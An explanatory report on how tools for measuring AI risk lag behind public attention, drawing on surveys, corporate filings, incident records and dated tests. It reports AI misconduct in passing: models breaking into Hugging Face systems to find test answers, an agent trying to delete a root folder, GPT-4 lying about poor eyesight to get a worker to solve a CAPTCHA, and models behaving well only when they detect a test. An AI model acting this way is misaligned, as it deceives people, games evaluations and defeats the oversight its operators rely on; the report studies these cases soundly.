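# The lag between public attention to AI risk and the tools for measuring it

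## What does it mean to say that risk measurement lags behind attention?

Measuring the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out how likely AI systems are to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Attention to those risks rose steeply after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, but the means of measuring them have grown more slowly. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports that testing of AI systems for safety, fairness and similar qualities is increasing but is not keeping up with technical advances or with AI adoption.

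Risk measurement lags behind attention when a risk gets wide attention before there is a tool that measures it well enough to guide a decision. The *lag* is the time between the two. *Attention* here means how much a public or an industry notices AI risk, as seen in surveys, news coverage and company filings. People can notice a risk and still be wrong about it, and attention is harder to define than the other yardsticks used for the lag. Stanford HAI mainly compares testing with deployment, while the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) compares testing with the growth of AI's abilities.

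### Risk, ability, tendency and harm

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × severity

Suppose one fault in a widely used system is certain to kill 100 people a year, and another has a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million. Both come to 100 expected deaths a year, but the first is much easier to measure. A list of accidents would reveal it within months. Thirty years of records would almost certainly contain no case of the second, and the same would be true if its yearly chance were one in a million. Some of the most discussed AI risks, such as help with biological weapons, are closer to the second fault, so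 measuring them requires evidence other than counts of past cases.

Usually it comes from tests of the AI system, and here it is easy to run three things together. An *ability* (researchers also say "capability") is what a system can do, and how well, under given conditions. A *tendency* (or "propensity") is how the system in fact behaves. Harm in use is what happens to people once the system meets real users, tools and institutions. A model that can write expert-level laboratory instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen has an ability. Whether it hands them to any stranger who asks is a matter of tendency. Whether anyone dies depends on much else: somebody has to want to do it, get hold of the materials and have the hands-on skill. As a rough sketch:

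P(harm) = P(someone tries) × P(the model helps, if someone tries) × P(the help makes the attempt succeed, if the model helps)

This leaves out a lot, including all the harm that AI causes without a malicious person involved. But it shows why an ability score is not a risk estimate. Tests of ability help estimate the last factor, and tests of tendency help estimate the middle one. Neither measures how many people will try. The uncertainties also multiply, so if analysts can estimate each factor only to within a tenfold range, the product of the three has a thousandfold range.

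Language models with similar abilities can differ in how they tend to behave. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which models given extra training to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly has separate headings for evaluating systems and for assessing their impact downstream. The United Nations panel goes further and argues that evaluations should cover the whole deployed system, meaning the model together with its tools, surroundings and users.

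### The tools

An *evaluation* is any structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The main tools, some for measuring risk and some for lowering it, are these:

- A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which makes different systems comparable. It stops being useful at *saturation*, when systems score so high that the test no longer tells them apart or shows their limits. Some sets of tasks yield a *time horizon*: the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes half the time. That is a measure of ability, and harm has no equivalent single number.
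- *Red-teaming* means having people or programs attack a system to find its failures before others do. Red teams can adapt to the system in front of them, which a benchmark cannot. But a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, especially if it had little time or access.
- An *uplift study* is an experiment that compares how well people do a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without AI help. It gets at *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what a person with a search engine could already do.
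- An *incident record* is a collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Human editors vet each entry in the AI Incident Database. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that gathers cases automatically from the news in many languages.
- A *safeguard* is a measure that lowers risk, such as a misuse filter, training to refuse, or monitoring. It is not a measuring tool, but somebody has to measure how well it works.
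- A *safety framework* is a developer's published plan stating which test results trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. They are mostly *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable models.

Developers report their tests and a model's known risks in a *system card*, which they publish with the model. A *third-party evaluator* is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models. Of all these tools, only incident records deal with harm directly, and they do so after it has happened.

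### Three meanings of "lag"

People who say that risk measurement lags behind attention may mean that the tools came late, that too few tools exist or they are used too little, or that the tools cannot measure what people need to know. Each can be true without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

Showing a delay requires a start date and an end date. Surveys and news archives can supply the start, when attention became widespread. The end is harder to set because it depends on which measure counts. If the first benchmark is enough, the tool for measuring bias came before the ChatGPT wave, since BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, dates from 2021. But Stanford HAI points out that a fairness measure that works for a hiring tool may not apply in a clinic. A measure that a hospital could rely on may not exist yet, and if that is the standard, we can give only a lower bound for the lag.

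Biological weapons are a partial example of this lag. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons. The tests were good enough for deciding to add safeguards, but they did not measure the size of the risk, so they were probably not good enough for deciding how strong the safeguards had to be.

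We can measure a shortfall in the number or use of tools by counting how many models have a result on a given safety test, recording who ran it, and checking whether coverage is growing as fast as deployment. Stanford HAI's table of published safety results for leading models is mostly empty. This is good evidence that developers publish few results, but weaker evidence that they do little testing, because they also run internal tests and red-teaming, which they rarely disclose in a form that outsiders can compare. Showing that companies test too little would require budgets, staff numbers and internal records.

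The number of tools available does not show how well they measure risk. The United Nations panel found over 40 types of AI governance instrument, but found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. Judging the tools requires comparing test results with later events, or having another team repeat a test to see whether the result holds. Without such evidence, the next best source is testimony from people who build the tools. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a July meeting of nearly 200 people from companies, universities and governments, mentions evaluations that use a fraction of the computing power of real deployment, and benchmarks on which models have overtaken the experts who grade them. This testimony is informed opinion rather than measurement, though it comes from people with little reason to criticize their own field.

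In an incident from the same month that is harder to dismiss, AI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking skill. They were looking for the answers to the test. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes the panel's later report on AI agents (systems that act with little supervision), in which the panel argues that the problem is "not only a question of speed". The panel considers it an open question whether today's safeguards will work at all once agents can understand them and plan around them.

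The distinction matters because each problem has a different remedy. Starting earlier or slowing the pace of new models would shorten a delay. Funding would help if existing tests are underused, as would rules requiring developers to run them and publish the results. None of these measures would fix a test that can't measure what people want it to measure. Even if every developer ran a weak test on every model, the risk would be no clearer.

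### The evaluation gap and the evidence dilemma

People in policy circles call the weakness of the tools the *evaluation gap*, meaning the difference between what pre-release tests show and what happens in real use. Bengio and colleagues find that pre-release results do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a system will be. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives two ways the gap arises: models produce inflated scores, and test settings differ from the world outside.

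When measurement lags behind attention, the true risk may be larger or smaller than the measured one. High benchmark scores often overstate how useful a model is for messy practical work, and they may overstate how useful it is to a criminal for the same reason. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, can cause the opposite error, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is.

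The *evidence dilemma* is the choice between acting on AI risk with limited evidence and waiting for more while harm may occur. Bengio and colleagues write that early action can entrench measures that do not work or even do damage, while waiting can leave society exposed. The United Nations panel stresses the danger of waiting, because it may be too late to intervene by the time the evidence exists.

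Better tests would ease this dilemma but not remove it, because some harms take years to appear. By the panel's figures, at least 24% of adults in the United States use chatbots for therapy or companionship. Bengio and colleagues note that little research has followed these users over time, and no test before release could replace five years of follow-up. How risky it is to wait depends largely on whether anyone can undo the decision later. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model after letting anyone download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

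### Four candidate causes

Bengio and colleagues sort ten obstacles to managing AI risk into four groups. As explanations of the lag, they are compatible but lead to different predictions.

- *Gaps in scientific understanding.* Developers cannot fully predict what training will produce, and researchers cannot reliably explain why a model gives a particular output. If this is the main cause, testers with ample money, full access and nothing to sell should still fail to produce good measures.
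- *Information asymmetries.* Developers know what data they used, what problems came up and how the internal tests went, and outsiders mostly do not. Nor can outsiders repeat the work, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If this is the bottleneck, outside testing should improve markedly wherever a developer grants real access.
- *Market failures.* Much of the harm from AI is an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. A company that holds back a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival. The telltale sign would be cheap, well-understood tests that companies do not run, or whose results they do not publish.
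- *Institutional design and coordination.* Major laws take years to write while models improve from month to month, and the same few models underlie products in many sectors and countries. Here one would expect to find good evidence on which nobody acts, for want of staff or authority.

Bengio and colleagues argue that two of the four causes, the gaps in science and information, create the evidence dilemma. Market and institutional failures then make it worse, and would persist even if the evidence were good. That ordering is plausible, but the failures could also cause the gaps, since a science of measurement will stay immature if nobody has a reason to pay for it.

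A single missing result rarely shows whether risk measurement lags behind attention. If a developer has published no fairness score for a new model, it may have no valid test, it may be keeping a score private, or it may have skipped the test to release the model sooner. Perhaps no regulator asked for a score.

### Attention can outrun risk

A lag is not by itself proof of neglect. Attention may simply have arrived before the harm. Reviewing evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread. They found no effect on overall employment either, only some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. If a harm is still small, a missing measure of it may just mean that there is little to measure. (Unfortunately, missing data is also what one would see if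 the harm were large and nobody had looked.)

Some delay is also unavoidable, because nobody can run an uplift study on a model that does not exist yet. A lag amounts to neglect only if somebody could have built or used a better tool sooner, at a reasonable cost, and did not.

A rise in recorded AI incidents cannot settle whether public attention fits the risk, because incident counts partly measure attention. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 cases in 2025, up from 233 the year before, but Stanford HAI warns that its coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases. The OECD's monitor also draws on the news. If journalists write more about AI, both counts will tend to rise even when the harm stays the same. The counts can also rise because more people use AI, even if each use becomes safer.

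## How did use of AI and awareness of its risks grow after 2022?

The number of people who use AI has risen almost continuously since late 2022. Americans' concern about AI jumped sharply in 2023, then leveled off. Large companies began warning investors about AI a little later, and those warnings were still becoming more common in 2025.

### Growth in use

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and announced a million users five days later. The bank UBS estimated that about 100 million people used it in January 2023. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists the weekly user counts that OpenAI has disclosed since: 100 million in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and over a billion at the end of August 2026. Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer product, told Kantrowitz in *ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google’s* that ChatGPT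 gained another 200 million within about two months. By early December more than 100 million people were paying for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

These are OpenAI's own figures, and they count a person who asks one question a week the same as one who works with ChatGPT all day. They also leave out rival chatbots. Google reports a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta reported more than a billion for its assistant in autumn 2025. Those numbers are not directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly figures, as TVN24 notes in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, because a monthly count includes people who came only once in four weeks. Adding the companies' figures together would count many people more than once, since many use several chatbots.

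Surveys avoid the double counting. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Of those surveyed, 49% said they used chatbots, up from roughly a third in 2024. Use at work was lower and grew more slowly, from 16% of workers in 2024 to 21%. Only 10% reported using chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship, although the United Nations panel puts therapy and companionship together at 24% of US adults or more. Differences in wording may explain much of that gap, but the number of people exposed to a much-discussed risk remains uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

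The share of organisations worldwide using AI rose from 55% in 2023 to 78% in 2024, according to *Mind the Governance Gap*, a study by ISS, which advises investors on corporate governance. Those figures come from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which put the share at 88% in 2025. The survey counts an organisation if even one department uses AI, which helps explain why the figure is so much higher than the share of workers who use it.

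The way people use AI has also changed. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", personal agents that run all the time and act without a prompt. With the user's permission a dot can sign in to websites, and it can pay for things once the user confirms each purchase. Mediasat reports that dots are on by default in ChatGPT's workspaces for large businesses. Counting users gives equal weight to someone who gives an agent access to their email and someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe in 2023, so it probably understates how much exposure to AI has grown.

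### Concern jumped once

Every year since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results for every year. The last column below gives the weekly figure for ChatGPT that OpenAI disclosed nearest to each survey, where there is one.

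| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | ChatGPT users worldwide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | not yet released |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 1 million in all (early December) |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 100 million a week (November) |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 200 million a week (August) |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | about 700 million a week (July) |
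| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | over 1 billion a week (end of August) |

Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. With a sample of that size, chance alone could move a result by up to 1.7 points either way, and somewhat more once the answers are weighted. The changes between 50% and 52% could therefore be chance, but the 14-point jump from 2022 to 2023 is far too big for that. After that jump, the number of weekly ChatGPT users rose about tenfold while concern stayed about the same.

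The total stayed flat because opposite changes in two age groups roughly cancelled out. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. Most adults under 30 use chatbots, but familiarity has evidently not reassured them. Work may be part of the reason, since 73% of them now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Among all adults, that figure rose from 64% to 71%, even though general concern about AI stayed flat.

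Pew's question is also imprecise. It asks about daily life and names no particular harm, so a person who fears a biological weapon and a person tired of customer service chatbots can give the same answer. And because it asks people to weigh concern against excitement, someone in the middle column who becomes both more worried and more excited can stay there.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a poll with Bentley University, found that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, compared with 31% in 2025 and 40% in 2023. Attitudes in Gallup's polling therefore improved for two years and then worsened, while Pew's results stayed flat. Gallup asks people to judge AI's effects and Pew asks how they feel, and it is hard to say which is the better guide. In both polls, concern was about as high in 2026 as in 2023.

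Gallup's other results for 2026 are mostly more negative than the year before. The share who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. The share expecting fewer jobs within ten years rose from 73% to 79%. The share who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI was 70%, up from 64% in 2024. Public awareness of AI has thus kept rising, although overall concern has not.

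Americans are unusually worried about AI by international standards. When Pew asked its question in 25 countries in the spring of 2025, the median share of people more concerned than excited was 34%, compared with 50% in the United States. In South Korea, where people took up chatbots quickly, it was 16%. So the American plateau is not worldwide, and exposure to AI does not by itself explain concern.

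We can't tell from these numbers whether the worry is justified. The Next Web cites an earlier Pew survey, from 2024, in which 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. The experts know more about the technology, but many also make their living from it.

The American series is convenient for dating the lag. If wide attention means that most adults are more concerned than excited about AI, the United States had reached that point by the summer of 2023. Most of the 25 countries had still not reached it two years later.

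### Did the warnings of 2023 lead opinion or follow it?

Three public events in 2023 did much to define AI risk as a political subject. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In November the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration on AI's risks. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the same time.

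The summit cannot have caused the jump in American concern. Pew ran its 2022 survey in mid-December, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and its 2023 survey in late July and early August, three months before the summit. The effect of the letter and the statement is harder to determine, because both came out between the two surveys, as did GPT-4 and ChatGPT's first eight months of publicity.

In a Monmouth University poll from January 2023, two months before the letter, 55% of Americans said they were already at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race.

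Pew found that concern rose from 2022 to 2023 by 16 points among people aged 65 and over and by 13 points among those under 30. If personal experience of chatbots had driven the change, concern would probably have risen most among the young, who were quicker to use them. A similar rise at every age looks more like an effect of news coverage. The most plausible order is that ChatGPT and the coverage of it moved opinion, the letter and the statement fed that coverage, and governments reacted, but this is a guess from two survey dates.

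### What companies tell their investors

Large US companies increasingly name AI as a risk in their annual reports. The Conference Board, a business research and membership organisation, counts how many companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, name it as a material risk. The share was 12% in 2023. It rose to 58% in 2024, according to Vien (2025), *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*. The Conference Board has published two figures for 2025. The share was 72% in reports available by 15 August (*7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, 2025) and 83% in data as of December (*In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, 2026). The 11-point difference between them is therefore not a further year's growth.

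Other researchers report different figures. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* cites a Maastricht University study in which 43% of filers mentioned AI among their risks in 2024, a sevenfold rise in two years. It also cites an Autonomy Institute review that found 380 of 503 reports added or deepened such language in 2025. The figures differ partly because of definitions. Vien notes that the Conference Board includes robotics and automation in "AI". Cooley PubCo (2024) reports a Bloomberg Law count in which 28% of S&P 500 companies already mentioned AI somewhere in their annual reports in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. That share rose gradually, to 35% in 2022 and then 41%. The share naming AI as a risk grew much faster, on both the Conference Board's count and the Maastricht one.

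US public companies make these disclosures in Form 10-K, the annual report they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. One part of the report must describe the material factors that make the company's shares a risky investment. Under the US Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important. The company does not have to estimate the probability or cost of the harm, and it need not have tested anything.

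Companies also have legal reasons to disclose risks. Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out, and a 1995 statute gives companies some protection from lawsuits over their forecasts if they include meaningful warnings. Adding a paragraph about AI takes little effort. *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (National Law Review, 2025) says that companies draft risk factors defensively and are influenced by what similar companies write. Once a few large banks have added a paragraph on AI, the lawyers at other banks have to explain why theirs is missing. One would expect such copying to produce a rise like the one from 12% to 72% in two years, whether or not the underlying risk had changed much.

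So a company that tests its AI systems thoroughly and one that has never tested them can print identical warnings. The warning also concerns losses to investors. Harm that a company's AI system does to strangers belongs in the report only so far as it might lead to a lawsuit, a fine or lost customers for the company.

The National Law Review argues against dismissing the disclosures altogether, because companies still choose which risks to stress, and that seems right. The Conference Board found that 38% of companies cited harm to their reputation in 2025. Within that group, the most common fear was that AI projects would fail to deliver what the company had promised, which is a risk of AI working too poorly to be useful. Cybersecurity was the second most cited risk, at 20% of companies, the same as in 2024, although the share naming any AI risk had risen by 14 points. In the survey of 130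 executives behind the later release, 58% picked cybersecurity and data breaches as one of the AI risks most significant to their company. The samples and questions differ, but the contrast is a reason not to read the filings as a ranking of management's worries.

### Who on the board understands AI?

The Conference Board reports that the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose from 1.5% in 2021 to only 2.7% in 2025, while the share with disclosed general technology expertise rose from 20% to 51%. Boards therefore appear to oversee a risk that very few of their members understand.

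But Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026) finds that two-thirds of the companies in the index have at least one non-executive director with AI skills. The two results must use different definitions. With about 11 directors to a board, 2.7% of all directors is roughly 150 people, who would cover only 30% of the index even if each sat at a different company. Nikitas's 2024 analysis, *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar*, put the share of companies with such a director at 13%. Definitions of expertise evidently range from a career in machine learning to a mention in a biography, and the 2.7% figure probably counts directors whose companies advertise them as AI experts.

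The executives' own view falls in between. In the Conference Board's survey, 23% called their board highly fluent in AI and 51% called it moderately fluent. *From Principles to Practice* describes the respondents as leaders in corporate governance, sustainability and citizenship, so they are the people who prepare papers for boards, and they may not be well placed to judge a board's technical knowledge.

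About 70% of them also said that AI now appears in their company's risk inventory or "heat map", a chart that ranks risks by likelihood and severity. In The Conference Board's podcast *AI Is Scaling Fast*, Andrew Jones, who wrote the survey, treats this as a mark of maturity because a risk on the map gets a rating and regular reviews. This is a real change in attention, but the rating is usually a manager's judgement and can be no better than the evidence the manager receives.

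### Policies, obstacles and mitigation

Stanford HAI and McKinsey surveyed business leaders in 2024 and 2025 about their organisations' responsible AI practices. The survey covers several regions but not China. Between the two surveys, the share of organisations with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%, and the share that give the main responsibility to a dedicated AI governance role rose from 14% to 17%. Average maturity rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale, where level 2 means a company is still working the practices into its operations and level 3 means it has all the necessary ones in place.

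When asked about obstacles, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training, up from 51% the year before. Budget constraints came second at 48% and regulatory uncertainty third at 41%. The share naming technical limitations rose from 32% to 38%, and only 14% named a lack of executive support. These answers suggest that ignorance slows progress more than indifference does, but they may understate indifference. The respondents were business leaders, few of whom would report their own lack of support, and budget constraints partly reflect decisions about priorities.

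The survey asked separately which risks the organisation considers relevant and which it actively works to reduce:

| Risk | Considered relevant, 2025 | Actively mitigated, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% |
| Displacement of workers | 16% | 11% |

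Companies do most about errors that would annoy their own customers. The widest gap in the table is for systems acting in ways nobody intended, a risk that grows as companies adopt agents. The share of organisations working on fairness fell from 29% in 2024 to 22%. Job loss, which worries most Americans, is close to the bottom of the list. In the Conference Board's survey, 75% of executives expected AI to disrupt employment on a large scale within three years, so companies may be aware of the problem but not regard it as a risk to themselves. Respondents judged for themselves which risks were "actively mitigated", so the figures don't show whether the measures work.

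### Recorded incidents

Recorded harms have risen as well. The yearly number of cases in the AI Incident Database stayed below 100 until 2022, then rose to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

Use grew even faster. ChatGPT went from 300 million weekly users in December 2024 to 800 million in October 2025. This doesn't show that AI became safer per user, because many of the recorded incidents don't involve chatbots that people use knowingly. Stanford HAI's cases from 2025 include swindlers who used fake video of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to court fans and get money from them, and fraudulent shopping sites that imitated a bankrupt American fabric retailer. The rate of such incidents should be calculated from the number of people criminals can reach.

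Each of those cases may have many victims but is counted only once. The same is true of an episode in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic posts after an update relaxed its filters. Because the cases differ so much, their total can double without harm doubling. The total can also stay flat while harm multiplies, if journalists lose interest in reporting deepfake scams as they become common. The database's bias towards English-language news distorts the count further.

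The company survey provides a partial check because its data does not come from news reports. The share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those with incidents, the proportion that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%, and the proportion that rated their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent at companies already affected but did not spread to new ones. However, 8% of a survey sample is a small group, and companies can report only the incidents they notice.

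### Awareness among people who build agents

Surveys of executives reveal little about the engineers who decide what to test. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers, each from a different team, who had handled risks in an AI agent meant for users. Before the interview, the developers rated how relevant various risks were to their product. During it, they ranked five of those risks by importance and explained their ranking. They then mapped the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce, along with the controls against each.

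The developers readily named risks. Nineteen raised inaccuracy, which matters more in an agent because a mistake in one step carries over into the next. Sixteen raised actions that nobody could explain or trace afterwards, and 14 raised leaks of confidential information. The security team at one developer's company had flagged an agent for trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains everything else. The developers rarely raised job losses or end users' privacy as central concerns.

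The developers gave priority to risks that threatened the product. When ranking risks, 14 gave weight to how well the agent did its task, 13 to whether users would adopt it, and 11 to compliance with regulation. Safeguards competed with other work. Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering effort involved, and 12 mentioned the loss of performance, since the usual way to make an agent safer is to let it do less. Fifteen described risks that were in another team's components or that they did not see as their job to address.

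One result suggests that commercial interests don't fully explain how developers ranked risks. Some ranked a risk lower when a fix looked easy, and higher because nobody yet knew how to deal with it. One developer put leaks of proprietary data near the top for that reason.

Even developers who were willing to address the risks lacked tools for doing so. Ten struggled to assess the risks at all. A developer of an agent for legal and compliance work said there was "almost no way to say that this is correct, this is incorrect". Others doubted that a general benchmark would reflect their own narrow use, or could not get enough real examples from clients to build their own test. Thirteen said that mature controls did not exist yet. Seventeen worried that the controls they had were inconsistent, often because the control was itself a language model, as unpredictable as the one it was checking.

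Lee and colleagues studied a single company with its own AI ethics board and recruited only people who had already worked on risk. Developers elsewhere are probably less aware of these problems. The numbers count only those who brought up a subject in their interviews, so the figure of ten developers struggling with assessment is closer to a minimum than an estimate. Within those limits, the interviews are good evidence that the people building a product can be aware of a risk without having any way to measure it.

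### The 2026 elections

By the autumn of 2026 attention had reached national politics. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties in that November's US midterm elections campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. The Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups favouring safety rules did well. WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda when it meets in January 2027, and expects hearings and subpoenas.

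## Which tools for measuring and reducing risk were built, and when?

By the summer of 2023, when most Americans had become more concerned than excited about AI, researchers had published tests for biased and false answers, and OpenAI had tested whether a model could help with weapons. For most harms, the first test appeared within a year of wide public attention. Test results took much longer to change how a company released a model, and for several harms there is no clear case of that happening.

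### Six harms, with dates

In the table, "wide attention" means the first event that put the harm in the national news as a problem with AI. Two columns cover use in a release decision: one gives the date by which a leading developer had tested for the harm before releasing a model, and the other gives the first release in which a test result led the developer to add safeguards or restrict access.

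| Harm | Wide attention | First published test | Tested before a release | Result changed a release | Does testing still work in 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | May 2016 | February 2018 (face analysis); October 2021 (BBQ) | by March 2023 | no clear case | Partly: leading models score almost alike |
| False statements | February 2023 | September 2021 | by March 2023 | no clear case | Yes, though error rates vary widely between tests |
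| Help with biological weapons | July 2023 | January 2024 | by March 2023 | May 2025 | Partly: good enough to trigger safeguards, not to size the risk |
| Cyberattack | January 2023 | December 2023 | by March 2023 | April 2026 | Partly: shows ability, not how many attacks will follow |
| Loss of control | March 2023 | March 2023 | by March 2023 | no clear case | Partly: broader assessments now supplement the early tests |
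| Harm to emotionally dependent users | October 2024 | August 2025 | by November 2025 | no clear case | Unproven |

The first test followed wide attention by 21 months for bias, 11 for cyberattack, ten for emotional dependence and six for biological weapons. For loss of control, the test and wide attention came in the same month. TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, was the first test for false statements and appeared in September 2021, 17 months before wide attention. The median delay is eight months.

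Changes to how developers released their models took longer, coming after 22 months for biological weapons and 39 months for cyberattack. Anthropic added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 after tests of whether it could help with biological weapons were inconclusive. In April 2026 it kept another model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because of its hacking ability. The other four harms have not yet led to a changed release, and the wait so far ranges from 26 months for emotional dependence to more than ten years for bias.

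These longer delays are partly due to the models, not just the tests. A test for a dangerous ability can change a release only once a model has that ability, and early models mostly did not. *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o failed all 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources. If that result was right, even a perfect test would not have changed the release.

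OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reported in March 2023 that the new model still reinforced social biases, and OpenAI released it anyway. Testers had found the problem, but nobody had decided how much bias was too much.

### How firm are the dates?

The attention dates are the softest because each depends on one event:

- **Bias:** the news site ProPublica reported that software for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones.
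- **False statements:** Google's chatbot Bard made a factual error in its own advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value.
- **Biological weapons:** Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned a US Senate subcommittee about them.
- **Cyberattack:** the security company Check Point described criminals using ChatGPT to write malicious software.
- **Loss of control:** the Future of Life Institute published its open letter.
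- **Emotional dependence:** a mother in Florida sued the companion chatbot service Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's death.

Other starting dates would change the delays a great deal. Counting from December 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning about AI made headlines, gives loss of control a delay of more than eight years. The delay for emotional dependence would grow from ten months to 29 if counted from March 2023, when Belgian newspapers reported a death linked to a chatbot.

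The publication dates of the tests are known to the month, but an older, lesser-known test may exist in any row, which would shorten the delay. The dates also depend on what counts as a test. The January 2024 date for biological weapons refers to two uplift studies, one by the research institute RAND and one by OpenAI. WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, followed in March. The dates for testing before release are upper bounds, since developers may have tested earlier without publishing anything. The two dates for changed releases are the firmest for public decisions, because Anthropic announced both. Nobody outside the companies can say how many models they delayed or altered in private.

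### Testing that began before ChatGPT

Some of the most important testing began before the public was paying attention. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to produce propaganda. It released that version nine months later, partly because a survey by Cornell University researchers found that readers judged its text only slightly more credible than text from the next smaller version. The survey informed a release decision three years before ChatGPT, although it addressed deliberate disinformation rather than unintentional error.

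OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to attack it that month. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity and law. OpenAI also built automatic tests for hate speech and for advice on self-harm or crime, and measured how often the model made things up. GPT-4 did 19 percentage points better than its predecessor at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points better at sticking to a document supplied by the user.

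To test for loss of control, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, early access to GPT-4. ARC examined whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help. In such tests, a program gives the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of actions it may take. The model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, while a person watches and can step in. According to TIME, GPT-4 once hired a freelance worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out machines, and claimed to have poor eyesight when the worker asked whether it was a robot. The researchers had to give it a hint about how to get past the puzzle. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to replicate on its own.

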